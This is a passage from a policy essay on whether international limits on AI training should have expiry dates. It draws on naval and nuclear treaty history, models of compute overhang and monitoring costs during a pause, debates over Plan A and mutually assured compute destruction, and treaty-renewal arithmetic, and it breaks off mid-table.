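Other differences make the experiments look too optimistic. A student whose partner defected lost a few cents and could retaliate in the next round, but a state that fell behind in AI might not get another chance. Students also saw defections immediately, while governments would have to rely on inspectors. Individual leaders may also matter, since *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* found that patience and skill at strategic reasoning affect which treaties decision makers prefer.

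The experiments are therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. They suggest that a known end encourages defection, mostly near the end. They cannot show whether states wait out agreements, because the students had no way to prepare for the end. Backward induction also predicts that parties will breach early rather than comply until the last day.

History can show whether a government prepared before an expiry date, but the preparation has three possible explanations. The date may have caused it. The government's interests may have changed, so it would have prepared even without the date. Or the government may have already decided to leave the agreement, and the date determined only when others could see the break.

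### The Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on February 6, 1922. It limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and gave Japan three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to the United States or Britain. The governments deposited their ratifications on August 17, 1923, according to the official text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

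Under Article XXIII, the treaty would run until at least December 31, 1936, and then continue until two years after any party gave notice, so it did not have a sunset clause in the strict sense. To end it on the earliest possible date, a government had to give notice by the end of 1934. Japan did so on December 29, and Time magazine reported that the whole world had long expected the move.

Japan had already begun to prepare. In October 1934 its naval staff asked for designs for a battleship with 18-inch guns. The treaty limited the ships that navies could build or acquire, so designing a larger one was lawful. Japan laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937, ten months after the limits ended. It displaced about 64,000 tons, almost twice the old limit.

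Japan's interests had changed well before 1934, although its departure from the naval treaties looks like a state waiting out an agreement. Many of its naval officers had resented the inferior ratio from the start, and they bitterly opposed the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which extended limits to smaller warships. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations. In the naval talks of 1934 and 1935 it demanded equality with the United States and Britain, and walked out in January 1936 when they refused.

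The treaty's minimum term explains why Japan gave notice in December 1934, but not why it wanted to leave. The term probably delayed the break, since Japan might well have left sooner if it could have withdrawn on short notice. The two-year notice period also gave the other navies time to respond.

Britain offers better evidence that an expiry date can cause a state to prepare. In Article 1 of the 1930 London treaty (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*), the parties agreed not to start building replacement battleships from 1931 through 1936. Britain designed and ordered two, the *King George V* and the *Prince of Wales*, while the ban was in force, and laid them down on January 1, 1937, the first day it was allowed to. Its old battleships had kept aging in the meantime, so Britain would have started this work earlier without the ban.

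But Britain still supported arms control. In March 1936 it had joined the United States and France in a new treaty that kept the 35,000-ton limit and was to run through 1942. The end of the building ban clearly determined when Britain started building, but both ships stayed within the new treaty's limits. Britain's preparation for the end of the ban was therefore not a sign of bad faith.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

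The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, while they negotiated a test ban in Geneva. They did so without a treaty or inspections. President Dwight Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for one year from October 31, 1958, and later extended the suspension to the end of 1959. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November 1958 and then stopped.

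After the American commitment not to test nuclear weapons expired, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union went another twenty months without a test, with no new end date set. Eisenhower had announced on December 29, 1959, that the United States would be free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet government had said it would not test unless the Western powers did.

On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and two days later it exploded a bomb. In March 1962 President John F. Kennedy told Americans that the Soviet Union had carried out more than 40 tests in two months and had secretly prepared them for many months. The test on October 30 yielded about 50 megatons and remains the largest nuclear explosion ever. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that in July Nikita Khrushchev told a meeting of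 nuclear scientists about the decision. Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev rebuked him publicly.

The halt had no expiry date by 1961, so an expiry date cannot have caused these preparations. Changed interests explain them better. Khrushchev was confronting the West over Berlin, where East Germany began building the Wall on August 13. France, which had not joined the halt, had tested its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet government cited the French tests to justify its own. Soviet weapon designers also had new devices they wanted to test.

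Soviet leaders may always have intended to resume testing when it suited them. Even so, the case would show that a state can secretly prepare to end a halt that has no end date. Such a halt may even give the other side less warning than a fixed-term one, since the other side does not know when to be ready. The United States carried out an underground test on September 15, 1961, but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. In his March address, Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

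### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, as the treaty counted them. Its ten-year term began on February 5, 2011. The two governments extended it by five years, the only extension it allowed, two days before it would have lapsed in February 2021.

New START was in trouble long before it expired in February 2026. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and, Finke notes, accused the United States of not complying. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits. The treaty had three years left to run, so the war and the collapse of relations with Washington explain the suspension much better than the expiry date does.

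Some American preparation did look ahead to New START's expiry. In October 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress advised the government to prepare to load stored warheads onto existing missiles. Preparing was lawful while the treaty was in force, but loading warheads on a large scale would have exceeded its limits, so the expiry date determined when the United States could do it. The commission's main reason for the advice was that the United States would soon face two nuclear rivals of comparable strength, since China was expanding its arsenal and was not a party to the treaty.

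In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea in October, but when the treaty expired he said he wanted a new, better one instead. Russia then said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

So far, this is weak evidence about whether states wait for limits to expire. A state that had been waiting for the limits to end would have had little reason to offer to extend them, unless it expected a refusal or thought the other side could expand faster. Russia would have given up little under the offer, because the offer did not restore inspections. Loading stored warheads would be the quickest way for either country to expand, and it is hard for outsiders to see. Ten months is also too short to show what either country will build without limits.

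### How far the record supports the charge

These cases are good evidence that governments schedule their preparations around an expiry date, but little evidence that the date makes them want to leave. British shipyards are the clearest example of a date prompting preparation. Japan and Russia, however, already had serious grievances, and the Soviet Union broke a halt that had no end date.

Three cases are too few to show whether states wait out an expiry date, particularly because all three ended badly. Agreements that survived a review date, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, count against the claim that states do this, while the Iran deal collapsed too early to test it. Some waiting may also go unnoticed, because a government that complied while hoping to race later, and then changed its mind or agreed to renew, would look like any other member.

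The naval case may also understate the danger for AI. The *King George V* and the *Yamato* each took about four years to complete, so rivals had time to respond. A state with its chips and data centers in place could finish a training run in months. A head start could therefore be decisive in 2032, although it hardly mattered in 1937, and even a state with no wish to race might prepare because it feared that others would.

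It is reasonable to fear that states will wait out limits on AI, but this is a stronger argument against letting the limits lapse automatically than against setting a date to review them. The Washington Naval Treaty continued unless a member gave notice, and the other navies had two years to respond after Japan gave notice. Finke's four-month notice period would give governments much less time, so they would also need inspectors who could detect preparations before anyone gave notice.

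## What builds up during a pause

A cap on training runs would still let a state do most of the work that a later training run requires. The computing capacity that builds up during a pause is called a compute overhang, and developers can use it once the pause ends. AI would then advance faster than before the pause, even if nobody had broken the agreement.

### What can grow within the limits

Companies use the same chips to serve customers and to train models, so a growing business gives them an ordinary reason to buy more. Inspectors could count the purchases, but they could not tell from the count whether the buyer meant to start a very large training run when the cap ended. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power has been growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, a stock would grow to about 50 times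 its size in five years.

Data centers and their power supply take longer to obtain. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. A staged breakout in AI would consist mostly of building this infrastructure during the term, so that training could start as soon as the limits ended. A state that waited until then to start building would need years to finish a cluster of that size.

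Ideas also accumulate. Researchers could test new algorithms on small models and save the promising ones until larger runs became legal. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, describes how this could happen under the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Companies would have to publish their algorithms, and governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. A state that broke the deal could gain a large advantage almost immediately by using the banned algorithms.

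Trained staff would be easy to keep during a pause, since running and adapting existing models takes many of the same skills as building new ones. But chips bought in 2028 would be well behind the newest ones by 2032, so a state that knew when the pause would end would do best to buy many of its chips shortly before then.

### How much faster development resumes

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models how research capacity grows during a pause. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of research. Research capacity therefore doubles every year.

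Suppose that developers pause for *d* months at the start of the model's 18-month path from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, and that research capacity grows at a monthly rate *γ*, which is ln 2 / 12 in the model. Gan's equations imply that the remaining work then takes

(1/*γ*) × ln[1 + (exp(18*γ*) − 1) × exp(−*γd*)] months.

The table applies this formula to pauses of different lengths. The last column replaces Gan's growth rate with the slower one that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI.

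| Length of pause | Months of work left, compute doubling every six months | Months of work left, compute growing 2.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18 |
| 1 year | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| 2 years | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 years | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 years | 1.0 | 3.2 |

A five-year pause would still delay the final result by more than three and a half years. But once it ended, people would have only one to three months to notice problems that would otherwise have emerged over a year and a half. The formula probably overestimates the speed of progress after long pauses, because some experiments take weeks no matter how many chips a company has.

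Preparation could also determine which state wins. A state that finished the term with four times its rival's computing power would do research twice as fast. If the rival needed 18 months to complete this stage, the better-prepared state would need about 11. It would have gained this lead of nearly seven months without breaking any rule.

### How quickly a follower could catch up

Most of Gan's paper concerns cheating during the pause. In its scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop capabilities research but continue safety research. The follower might secretly resume capabilities research, and the leader would have to find out and restart its own before the follower overtook it.

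The follower would need longer than six months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already done. In the model, this learning closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks, and the follower's own weaker research has to do more of the work. If the follower's own research speed is a constant *a*, the gap is *G*, and learning from the leader closes a share *δ* of the gap each month, the catch-up time is

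(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*).

In the full model, research speeds up over time, and the catch-up time at the start of the pause is 12 months. It falls to 8.61 months after one year of compliance and 5.74 after two, because growing computing power would make a secret program faster. Inspectors who compared only the two countries' best models would see the same gap throughout.

The leader has only until the follower catches up to respond to a violation. If inspectors needed ten months to detect a violation, they could still warn the leader in time about one that began on the first day of the pause. If the violation began a year later, the warning would come too late, because the follower would overtake the leader 8.61 months after it began.

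### What it costs to deter cheating

Gan then asks how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. In the main example, each country values an open race at 1.0 and mutual restraint at 2.5, before paying for monitoring. A successful breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that attempts it and 0.6 to the country that keeps waiting. If the complying country discovers the breakout in time, it restarts and both countries get the open-race value of 1.0.

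If monitoring produces an average of *m* findings a month about a country that is cheating, the chance of catching it within a window of *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*). Cheating raises a country's payoff by 0.7 if it succeeds and lowers it by 1.5 if it is caught, so a 32% chance of being caught removes the expected gain. In a shorter window, inspectors need more findings a month to maintain that 32% chance, and monitoring costs more.

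Each country will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring, which is how much better restraint is than a race.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Value of restraint after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The cost of enough monitoring reaches 1.5 when the window falls to 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause. After that, both countries would rather race than pay it.

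Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. The two countries could also agree that the follower will do as much safety research as the leader, and verify it. This makes restraint safer and so more valuable, which extends cooperation to month 25.5. But if the leader needs one month to restart after a warning, cooperation lasts only until month 14.8, and if it needs two, until month 10.9.

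Deterrence in this model is limited, because a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. Monitoring good enough to catch cheating half the time would cost each country about 1.56 even on the first day, slightly more than either would pay. The agreement therefore relies on both governments weighing the odds as they do in the model, and it would probably not stop a government that valued winning more highly.

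### Which inputs Gan assumed

The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan chose the values that countries place on survival and control, the cost of monitoring, the growth of computing power and the 12-month window for the follower to respond to a secret advance by the leader. Fitting the model to these figures produced the estimate that the follower relies on the leader for 81% of its initial progress, a share nobody has measured.

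Changing the inputs can move the dates a lot. If computing power grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, cooperation lasts about two and a half years instead of 18.9 months, according to a rough calculation with Gan's equations. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and cooperation would fail from the start unless monitoring were cheaper.

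The results also depend on how dangerous governments think a race would be. A race has a 40% chance of catastrophe in the main example, but an 80% chance in Gan's simulation of AI development. At 80%, a leader that discovered a breakout would prefer to keep waiting, because restarting would probably lead to disaster. Its threat to restart would become credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation would last only until month 10.4.

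Gan assumes that a breakout succeeds once the follower passes the halted leader. But in the simulation, a leader that resumed on schedule after three years would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. The payoffs in the example are therefore justified only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it for military advantage. The finding that the window shrinks as computing power grows is much more reliable than any of the dates.

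### How much danger a mutual pause removes

The simulation also estimates the chance of a global catastrophe, which includes losing control of AI. It assumes that both countries comply and continue safety research. It also assumes that the first country to build AI that surpasses human scientists ends the danger from both programs, perhaps by using its AI for defense.

| Length of mutual pause | Chance of catastrophe |
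|---|---|
| None, both countries race | 80% |
| 12 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 2.3% |
| 48 months | 1.5% |

In Gan's model, the first year of a pause removes 53 percentage points of risk and the fourth removes less than one, so a pause of two or three years would achieve nearly everything a longer one could. But Gan assumes a 75% risk for a leader developing at full speed, and sets the rate at which safety research lowers that risk to match another judgment by the AI Futures Project. If the period of rapid development takes 36 months instead of 18, a two-year pause still leaves a 26% risk, and a three-year pause leaves 10%.

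The assumption about who ends the danger matters even more. If each country's program remains dangerous until that country finishes, the risk is 99% in a race and still 79% after a two-year mutual pause. Most of the remaining danger comes from the follower, whose safety research proceeds at half the leader's rate. In a related case where only the leader pauses, for one year, raising the follower's safety research to the leader's rate lowers the risk from 94% to 62%. The follower's safety research during a pause can therefore matter as much as the length of the pause.

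### Cheating and preparing near the end

A complying state is exposed to a secret breakout only until it responds or the pause ends. A follower that began cheating three months before the end of a two-year pause would need more than six months to overtake the leader. Even if nobody detected the violation, the leader would resume on schedule with a smaller lead.

With Gan's figures, a breakout in roughly the last seven months of a two-year pause could not overtake the leader. In a one-year pause, a follower that cheated from the first day would only just catch up by the end. A near expiry date therefore reduces what a state can gain by cheating. A known end date still tempts states to defect in the last round, as game theory predicts, but by then the other side is about to resume anyway.

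Preparation becomes more attractive as the end of a pause approaches. A state that buys chips six months before the limits end knows it can soon use them for training, while they are still nearly new. Under a moratorium with no end date, it might never be allowed to use the same chips for a large training run. Until the limits end, revenue from serving customers can cover much of the cost of preparation.

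Gan's model leaves this out because it assumes computing power grows at the same rate whatever the agreement says. An expiry date could speed up purchases, which would leave less time to respond to anything the remaining monitoring detects and make the race afterward faster. Inspectors should therefore pay more attention to chip orders, construction and power contracts in the last years of a fixed term. But if the purchases are lawful, reporting them gives other governments no grounds to punish anyone. A treaty meant to prevent a staged breakout therefore has to limit some of the preparations themselves.

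### The dry tinder objection to Plan A

Plan A would deliberately build a large overhang. From about 2030, it would hold back software progress while computing power continued to grow, so that AI improved mainly through larger models. In July 2026, Davidson compared this to stopping a fire outside a city and then building structures of dry tinder to help study the fire.

According to Forethought, the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as without the deal, so what would have taken a year could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, and the same progress could take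 less than a day.

Gan's assumption about computing power gives a smaller effect. The explosion would be 10 times as fast in 2033, fitting a year of progress into about five weeks, and 100 times as fast in 2040, fitting it into about four days. Even these speeds may be too high, since some experiments cannot be hurried. But most governments would need much longer than five weeks to investigate a problem and agree on a response.

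Davidson concludes that the pause would be unstable, because a project that secretly began an intelligence explosion might have superintelligence within a week, and fear of this could lead others to act first. Davidson also concludes that if a race did follow, it would be more dangerous than if governments had never made the deal.

How much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. If an unrestrained race would almost certainly end in extinction, speeding it up could not make the outcome much worse. Davidson thinks dry tinder is much more dangerous if, without a deal, a shortage of computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion and kept the risk of extinction at around 10%. In that case, a plan meant to prevent an explosion could make one possible.

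### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China each be able to destroy the other's new data centers if their deal breaks down. Daniel Kokotajlo explains this plan for "mutually assured compute destruction" in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. New chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country.

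The aim is to return both countries to roughly where they were before the deal. Each country would keep a protected stock of chips matching what it had then, and destroy what it had built since. Placing the data centers abroad would also make war less likely, because neither country would have to fire missiles at the other's territory to destroy them.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a similar form of deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Under Plan A, states would agree in advance to make their data centers vulnerable.

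If an intelligence explosion took days, inspectors would have to detect it and a government would have to act on the warning within hours. The country that broke the deal might also save its most important research before losing its data centers. Enforcement would be harder with more countries. If Europe caught up, it might place some data centers within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, and neither could then stop Europe alone.

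Davidson worries most that governments would not go through with destroying a rival's data centers. A country threatens nuclear retaliation to deter others from destroying its cities, but here it would have to strike first, knowing that it would lose its own data centers in return. It would also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and robots, or the rival could quickly rebuild. By then, these factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy.

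China would have an additional reason to hesitate before destroying the data centers if it discovered an American breakout, because doing so would weaken its position in the race that followed. Forethought cites the plan's figures for 2040, in which China has a little more than half as much computing power as the United States. The protected stocks would leave it with only a tenth as much.

Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to destroy the data centers without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could wreck both economies. Governments would also be handing AI a decision they face because they do not yet trust it.

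*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) adds that there would be no clear signal to act on. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts could disagree about whether a new training method was dangerous. The essay also objects that Plan A has no procedure other than threats for settling such disputes, and that a government might use the destruction for other purposes. For example, a country that depended less on AI could gain an advantage by crippling both economies.

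Kokotajlo accepted that the costs would be enormous and considered this useful, because it would keep governments from destroying data centers over a trade dispute. They would do it only to prevent something worse, and would handle lesser disagreements through diplomacy. When the interviewer asked whether a government might refuse to act, he agreed that one might. He imagined the United States going ahead with superintelligence while other countries hoped it would be safe. He still thought this would be better than the current course, since researchers would have had several more years to study the problem.

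This is a good answer if the extra years produce a lot of safety research and other governments hold back because the remaining risk is low. It does not address Davidson's worry about a government that sees a serious danger but hesitates for a few days or cannot bear the cost. In either case, the overhang would remain and the safeguard would have failed.

Host countries may also be hard to find. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes one reader, Kyle Corbitt, who could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers. Kokotajlo is not committed to Canada and expects some country would agree in return for money or influence over AI.

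The threat of destruction is designed for an agreement that breaks down. Under a sunset clause, the limits would expire without either country breaking the agreement, and both could start using their new chips immediately. Drafters would have to decide separately what to do about the overhang on that date.

### Capping chip production

Governments could prevent much of the overhang by limiting chips instead of planning to destroy them. Davidson's alternative to Plan A is to ban new data centers and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, countries would first have to build the extra capacity, which would take time and be easy to notice. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing.

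Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative" but gives several reasons for preferring more chips. Governments can destroy a data center but cannot make people forget an algorithm. New algorithms may also bring new kinds of failure, whereas larger versions of familiar models should behave more predictably. And a world with plenty of chips could use safer methods even if they needed ten times as much computing power.

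A ban on new chips would also limit AI's economic benefits while the agreement lasted. Secret projects could benefit more easily from software advances than from chips they did not have. Kokotajlo argues that such projects would pose little threat in the short term if about 99% of the relevant computing power were under inspection.

Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but would start by limiting chips, because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments that later needed more computing power could build it, though this would take a while. If they instead allowed a huge buildup and then could not control it, they would have to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world. This argument is stronger for an agreement with an end date, because the date gives everyone a reason to build chips.

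Governments could limit the growth of computing power instead of imposing a complete ban. In the Plan A scenario, computing power grows about fivefold a year until 2033 and no more than about twofold a year after that, and countries trade permits for it. Applying the lower rate from the start would leave a far smaller overhang, because computing power could grow only 32-fold over five years instead of more than 3,000-fold.

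### Raising the limits in steps

An agreement could also release the overhang gradually. If computing power grew 2.2 times a year during a five-year cap on training runs, a developer could start a run about 50 times larger when the cap ended. Instead of ending the cap all at once, governments could double it every three months for two years. Researchers could then study each somewhat more capable generation of models before developers built the next. Iran's enrichment plan was similar, with capacity growing in stages after the first limits ended.

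Eight doublings would raise the cap 256-fold, about enough to use up the 50-fold overhang and the further fivefold growth in computing power during those two years. Any schedule that eventually releases all the stored capacity has to let training runs grow faster than computing power does. Here, training runs would grow 16-fold a year while computing power grew 2.2-fold. Governments can spread the jump over a longer period, but the total increase would be smaller only if the overhang were smaller.

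Raising the limit in steps would also reduce the reward for preparing during the pause. A state that had bought far more chips than its rivals could not use them all for one enormous training run as soon as the pause ended. It could still use them for many smaller experiments, so the limit should apply to total research computing as well as to the largest run. Kokotajlo has suggested a domestic rule that companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which he thinks governments could check fairly easily. An international version could raise the research share in stages.

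A shared ceiling lets followers catch up with the leader, and Gan's model suggests that this makes an agreement harder to maintain. If two equally capable countries need a 12-month lead to win decisively, cooperation lasts 12.4 months instead of 18.9. If a six-month lead is enough, cooperation fails from the start at the same monitoring cost. Plan A would also let followers catch up by making research public, although it is meant to spread AI so that no company or country gains too much power. Governments that raise the ceiling together would therefore need to improve their monitoring before each increase, because a breakout from a higher ceiling would be faster and harder to answer.

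## How long agreements survive, and what happens at renewal

Any plan to raise AI limits in steps assumes that the agreement will still be in force when each step is due. An agreement with no end date seems more likely to last, because nobody has to win a vote to keep it going. But governments can leave most agreements on short notice, and several arms treaties with no end date have ended that way.

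### Treaties with and without an end date

Washington and Moscow have signed arms control treaties both with and without end dates. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses, had no end date and lasted almost 30 years, until the United States withdrew in June 2002 after giving six months' notice. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty also had no end date and lasted 31 years. The 1991 START treaty and New START had end dates, and each was in force for 15 years. Together they limited long-range nuclear weapons for about as long as either undated treaty lasted, with a 14-month gap between them.

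Expiry did not always lead to a buildup. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. The freeze expired in October 1977 without a replacement. Both governments said they would keep to it while they negotiated, and neither rushed to exceed it. A few months' head start mattered much less with missiles than it could with AI.

These are only a few treaties between the same two countries, but comparing the lifespans of many more agreements can mislead. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko found that formal US treaties stay in force longer than executive agreements, which a president can conclude without submitting them to the Senate as treaties. He took this as a sign that treaties are the more serious commitment. Koremenos objected in 2019 that his method counts an agreement as a failure when it ends on schedule. The United States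 and Taiwan, for example, cooperated on American farm exports for a decade through four short agreements, concluded between 1957 and 1967, that each covered different goods and amounts.

A treaty can also last because it requires little of its parties. Koremenos argues that states committed themselves more deeply in the coffee agreements, which had end dates, than in the convention against racial discrimination, which has none. If nobody checks compliance, a treaty can also remain in force long after a party has stopped obeying it. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research center at Uppsala University, examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight.

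### What governments usually write

Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016) gives the best general picture of how long states promise to cooperate. Most of the 234 agreements in her random sample have a finite term, including just over half of the environmental agreements and over 80% of the economic ones. A government that asked for an end date in an AI agreement would therefore be making an ordinary request.

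Most agreements also let a state leave early. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016), a chapter of the same book, reports that 70% of the sample have withdrawal provisions and 19% have escape clauses, which let a state set an obligation aside for a time without leaving. Some agreements have both. Only 13 of the 234 have no end date, withdrawal provision or escape clause.

Terms and notice periods vary a lot. Nuclear arms agreements have had terms of five years (the 1972 freeze), ten (New START), fifteen (START) and twenty-five (the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT). A member can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, but a member of the Paris climate agreement had to wait three years before giving a year's notice. A state that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty must protect existing foreign investments for another twenty years.

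Drafters can therefore set a treaty's duration separately from that of its obligations. *Temporal Validity of International Investment Agreements*, an OECD survey of 2,061 bilateral treaties, examines both. An AI agreement could take the same approach, for example by ending the cap on training runs in 2031 but continuing inspections of large data centers until 2036.

End dates also seem to make agreements quicker to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) finds that agreements without one took twice as long to negotiate. This is probably because states bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer, though part of the difference may be that subjects needing permanent rules are harder to negotiate anyway. If AGI could arrive within three years, an extra year of talks would use up a third of the time the agreement was meant to cover.

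### A 7% chance of breakdown each year

Plan A gives its proposed US-Chinese deal about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports the figure as roughly 48%. The estimate applies only if governments make the deal, which individual authors give a 3% to 15% chance.

If the hazard rate *h* is constant, a 50% chance that the deal stops working within ten years means *h* = ln 2 / 10, or about 7% a year. The chance that the deal is still working after *D* years is exp(−*hD*), and the average number of years it works within a *D*-year term is (1 − exp(−*hD*)) / *h*.

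| Term | Chance the deal still works at the end | Average years of working restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 71% | 4.2 |
| 10 years | 50% | 7.2 |
| 20 years | 25% | 10.8 |
| No end date | None | 14.4 |

Each year added to an agreement's term adds less actual restraint than the one before. Extending the term from 10 years to 20 adds only 3.6 years of restraint on average, because half the time the agreement has already failed by year 10. Scher and colleagues say their proposed halt might have to last for decades. At this hazard rate, it would have a one-in-eight chance of lasting 30 years.

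The hazard rate may not be constant. If it were 10% a year for the first five years and 4% afterward, because governments got used to the limits, the agreement would have a 33% chance of lasting 20 years. If it instead rose from 4% to 10% after five years, because stored computing power made leaving more attractive, the chance would be 18%. Both versions give about a 50% chance of lasting ten years, so the ten-year estimate is a poor guide to survival over longer terms.

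Past treaties imply a lower rate, though only roughly. The two undated treaties between Washington and Moscow both ended after a combined 61 years in force, or about 3% a year. At that rate, an AI deal would have a 28% chance of ending within ten years. But the AI figure also counts serious weakening, and the United States had publicly accused Russia of violating the missile treaty for five years before leaving it. Plan A would also intrude much further into each country's economy than those treaties did. A figure well above 3% is therefore reasonable, although the exact number is a guess.

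Friedman doubts that better inspections would lower the risk much. Inspectors can detect violations, but they cannot give a state a reason to keep accepting the rules as technology, leaders and relative power change. One of Plan A's authors also considers breakdown a bigger threat than cheating, and estimates a chance of around 20% that a secret project overtakes the deal or is about to.

### What an end date costs

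The same arithmetic can compare an undated agreement with a series of five-year terms. Suppose that the hazard rate is 7% for both, and that a failure to renew ends restraint for good. The undated agreement then gives an average of 14.4 years of working restraint. The series gives 9.7 years if the parties have an 80% chance of renewing each time, and 6.5 years if the chance is 50%.

An end date might also make breakdown during the term less likely, because an unhappy government could wait for the date instead of walking out. With an 80% chance of renewal, the date would have to cut the yearly risk of breakdown from 7% to about 3% to offset the risk of a lapse. Nobody has shown that end dates reduce it that much. The case for a date is stronger if governments would otherwise refuse to sign.

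### How the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

The NPT is the main example of a fixed term that became permanent. Koremenos (2016) notes in *Conclusion* that states were still negotiating its duration six years after talks began. The treaty took effect in March 1970, and Article X provided for a majority of the parties to decide 25 years later how long to extend it.

Delegates from about 175 states met in New York in April 1995 to decide how long to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted to extend it indefinitely, and Canada introduced a resolution to do so that already had more than a hundred sponsors, a majority of the parties. Indonesia and about ten other states proposed 25-year terms that would renew automatically unless a majority decided otherwise. They wanted the nuclear powers to have to account for their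 progress on disarmament at the end of each term. Egypt and other Arab states objected to promising permanent restraint while Israel, widely believed to have nuclear weapons, stayed outside the treaty.

Supporters of an indefinite extension could have won a vote. But a permanent treaty imposed on dozens of unwilling members would have had less authority, and some of them might have left. The opponents' leverage came from the supporters' wish for unity.

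The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, put together a package based partly on South African proposals. The parties adopted it without a vote on May 11, 1995. They extended the treaty indefinitely, agreed to more thorough reviews every five years, and set out principles that included finishing a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, negotiating a ban on producing uranium and plutonium for weapons, and reducing nuclear arsenals. They also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

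The extension took effect at once and did not depend on anyone keeping the other promises. China tested a nuclear weapon four days later, and in June France announced that it would resume testing. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. No treaty bans the production of material for nuclear weapons. The NPT's members later agreed to hold a conference in 2012 on the Middle East zone, but it did not take place that year, and Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in protest in 2013.

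Many states without nuclear weapons have since complained that they gave up their leverage in 1995. The complaint is partly fair, because they gave up a date on which the nuclear powers needed their agreement and received promises they could not enforce. But their leverage was always limited. Article X did not let the conference end the treaty, and most members wanted it to continue because it restrained their neighbors. Under Indonesia's proposal, the next decision would not have come until 2020, and a majority would probably have renewed the treaty then too.

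In 1995 the states without nuclear weapons kept their side of the bargain first, as critics said the United States had done in the Iran deal. A government asked to make AI limits permanent would face the same problem if the leading states offered future benefits in return. It could insist on receiving some of those benefits before the vote, or agree to permanence in stages.

Although the NPT is now permanent, any party can still withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

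### Four renewal defaults for one AI agreement

Suppose ten states, including the United States and China, cap the size of training runs for five years from January 2027. They meet in late 2031 but can't agree on what happens next. The table shows the outcome under each default they could have written into the treaty. The last row assumes that they had already raised the cap and that one state now accuses another of breaking the new limit.

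| Default | Result of a deadlock | Who holds the veto | Who gains by delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse unless all renew | The cap ends | Any state can block renewal | States that want to race |
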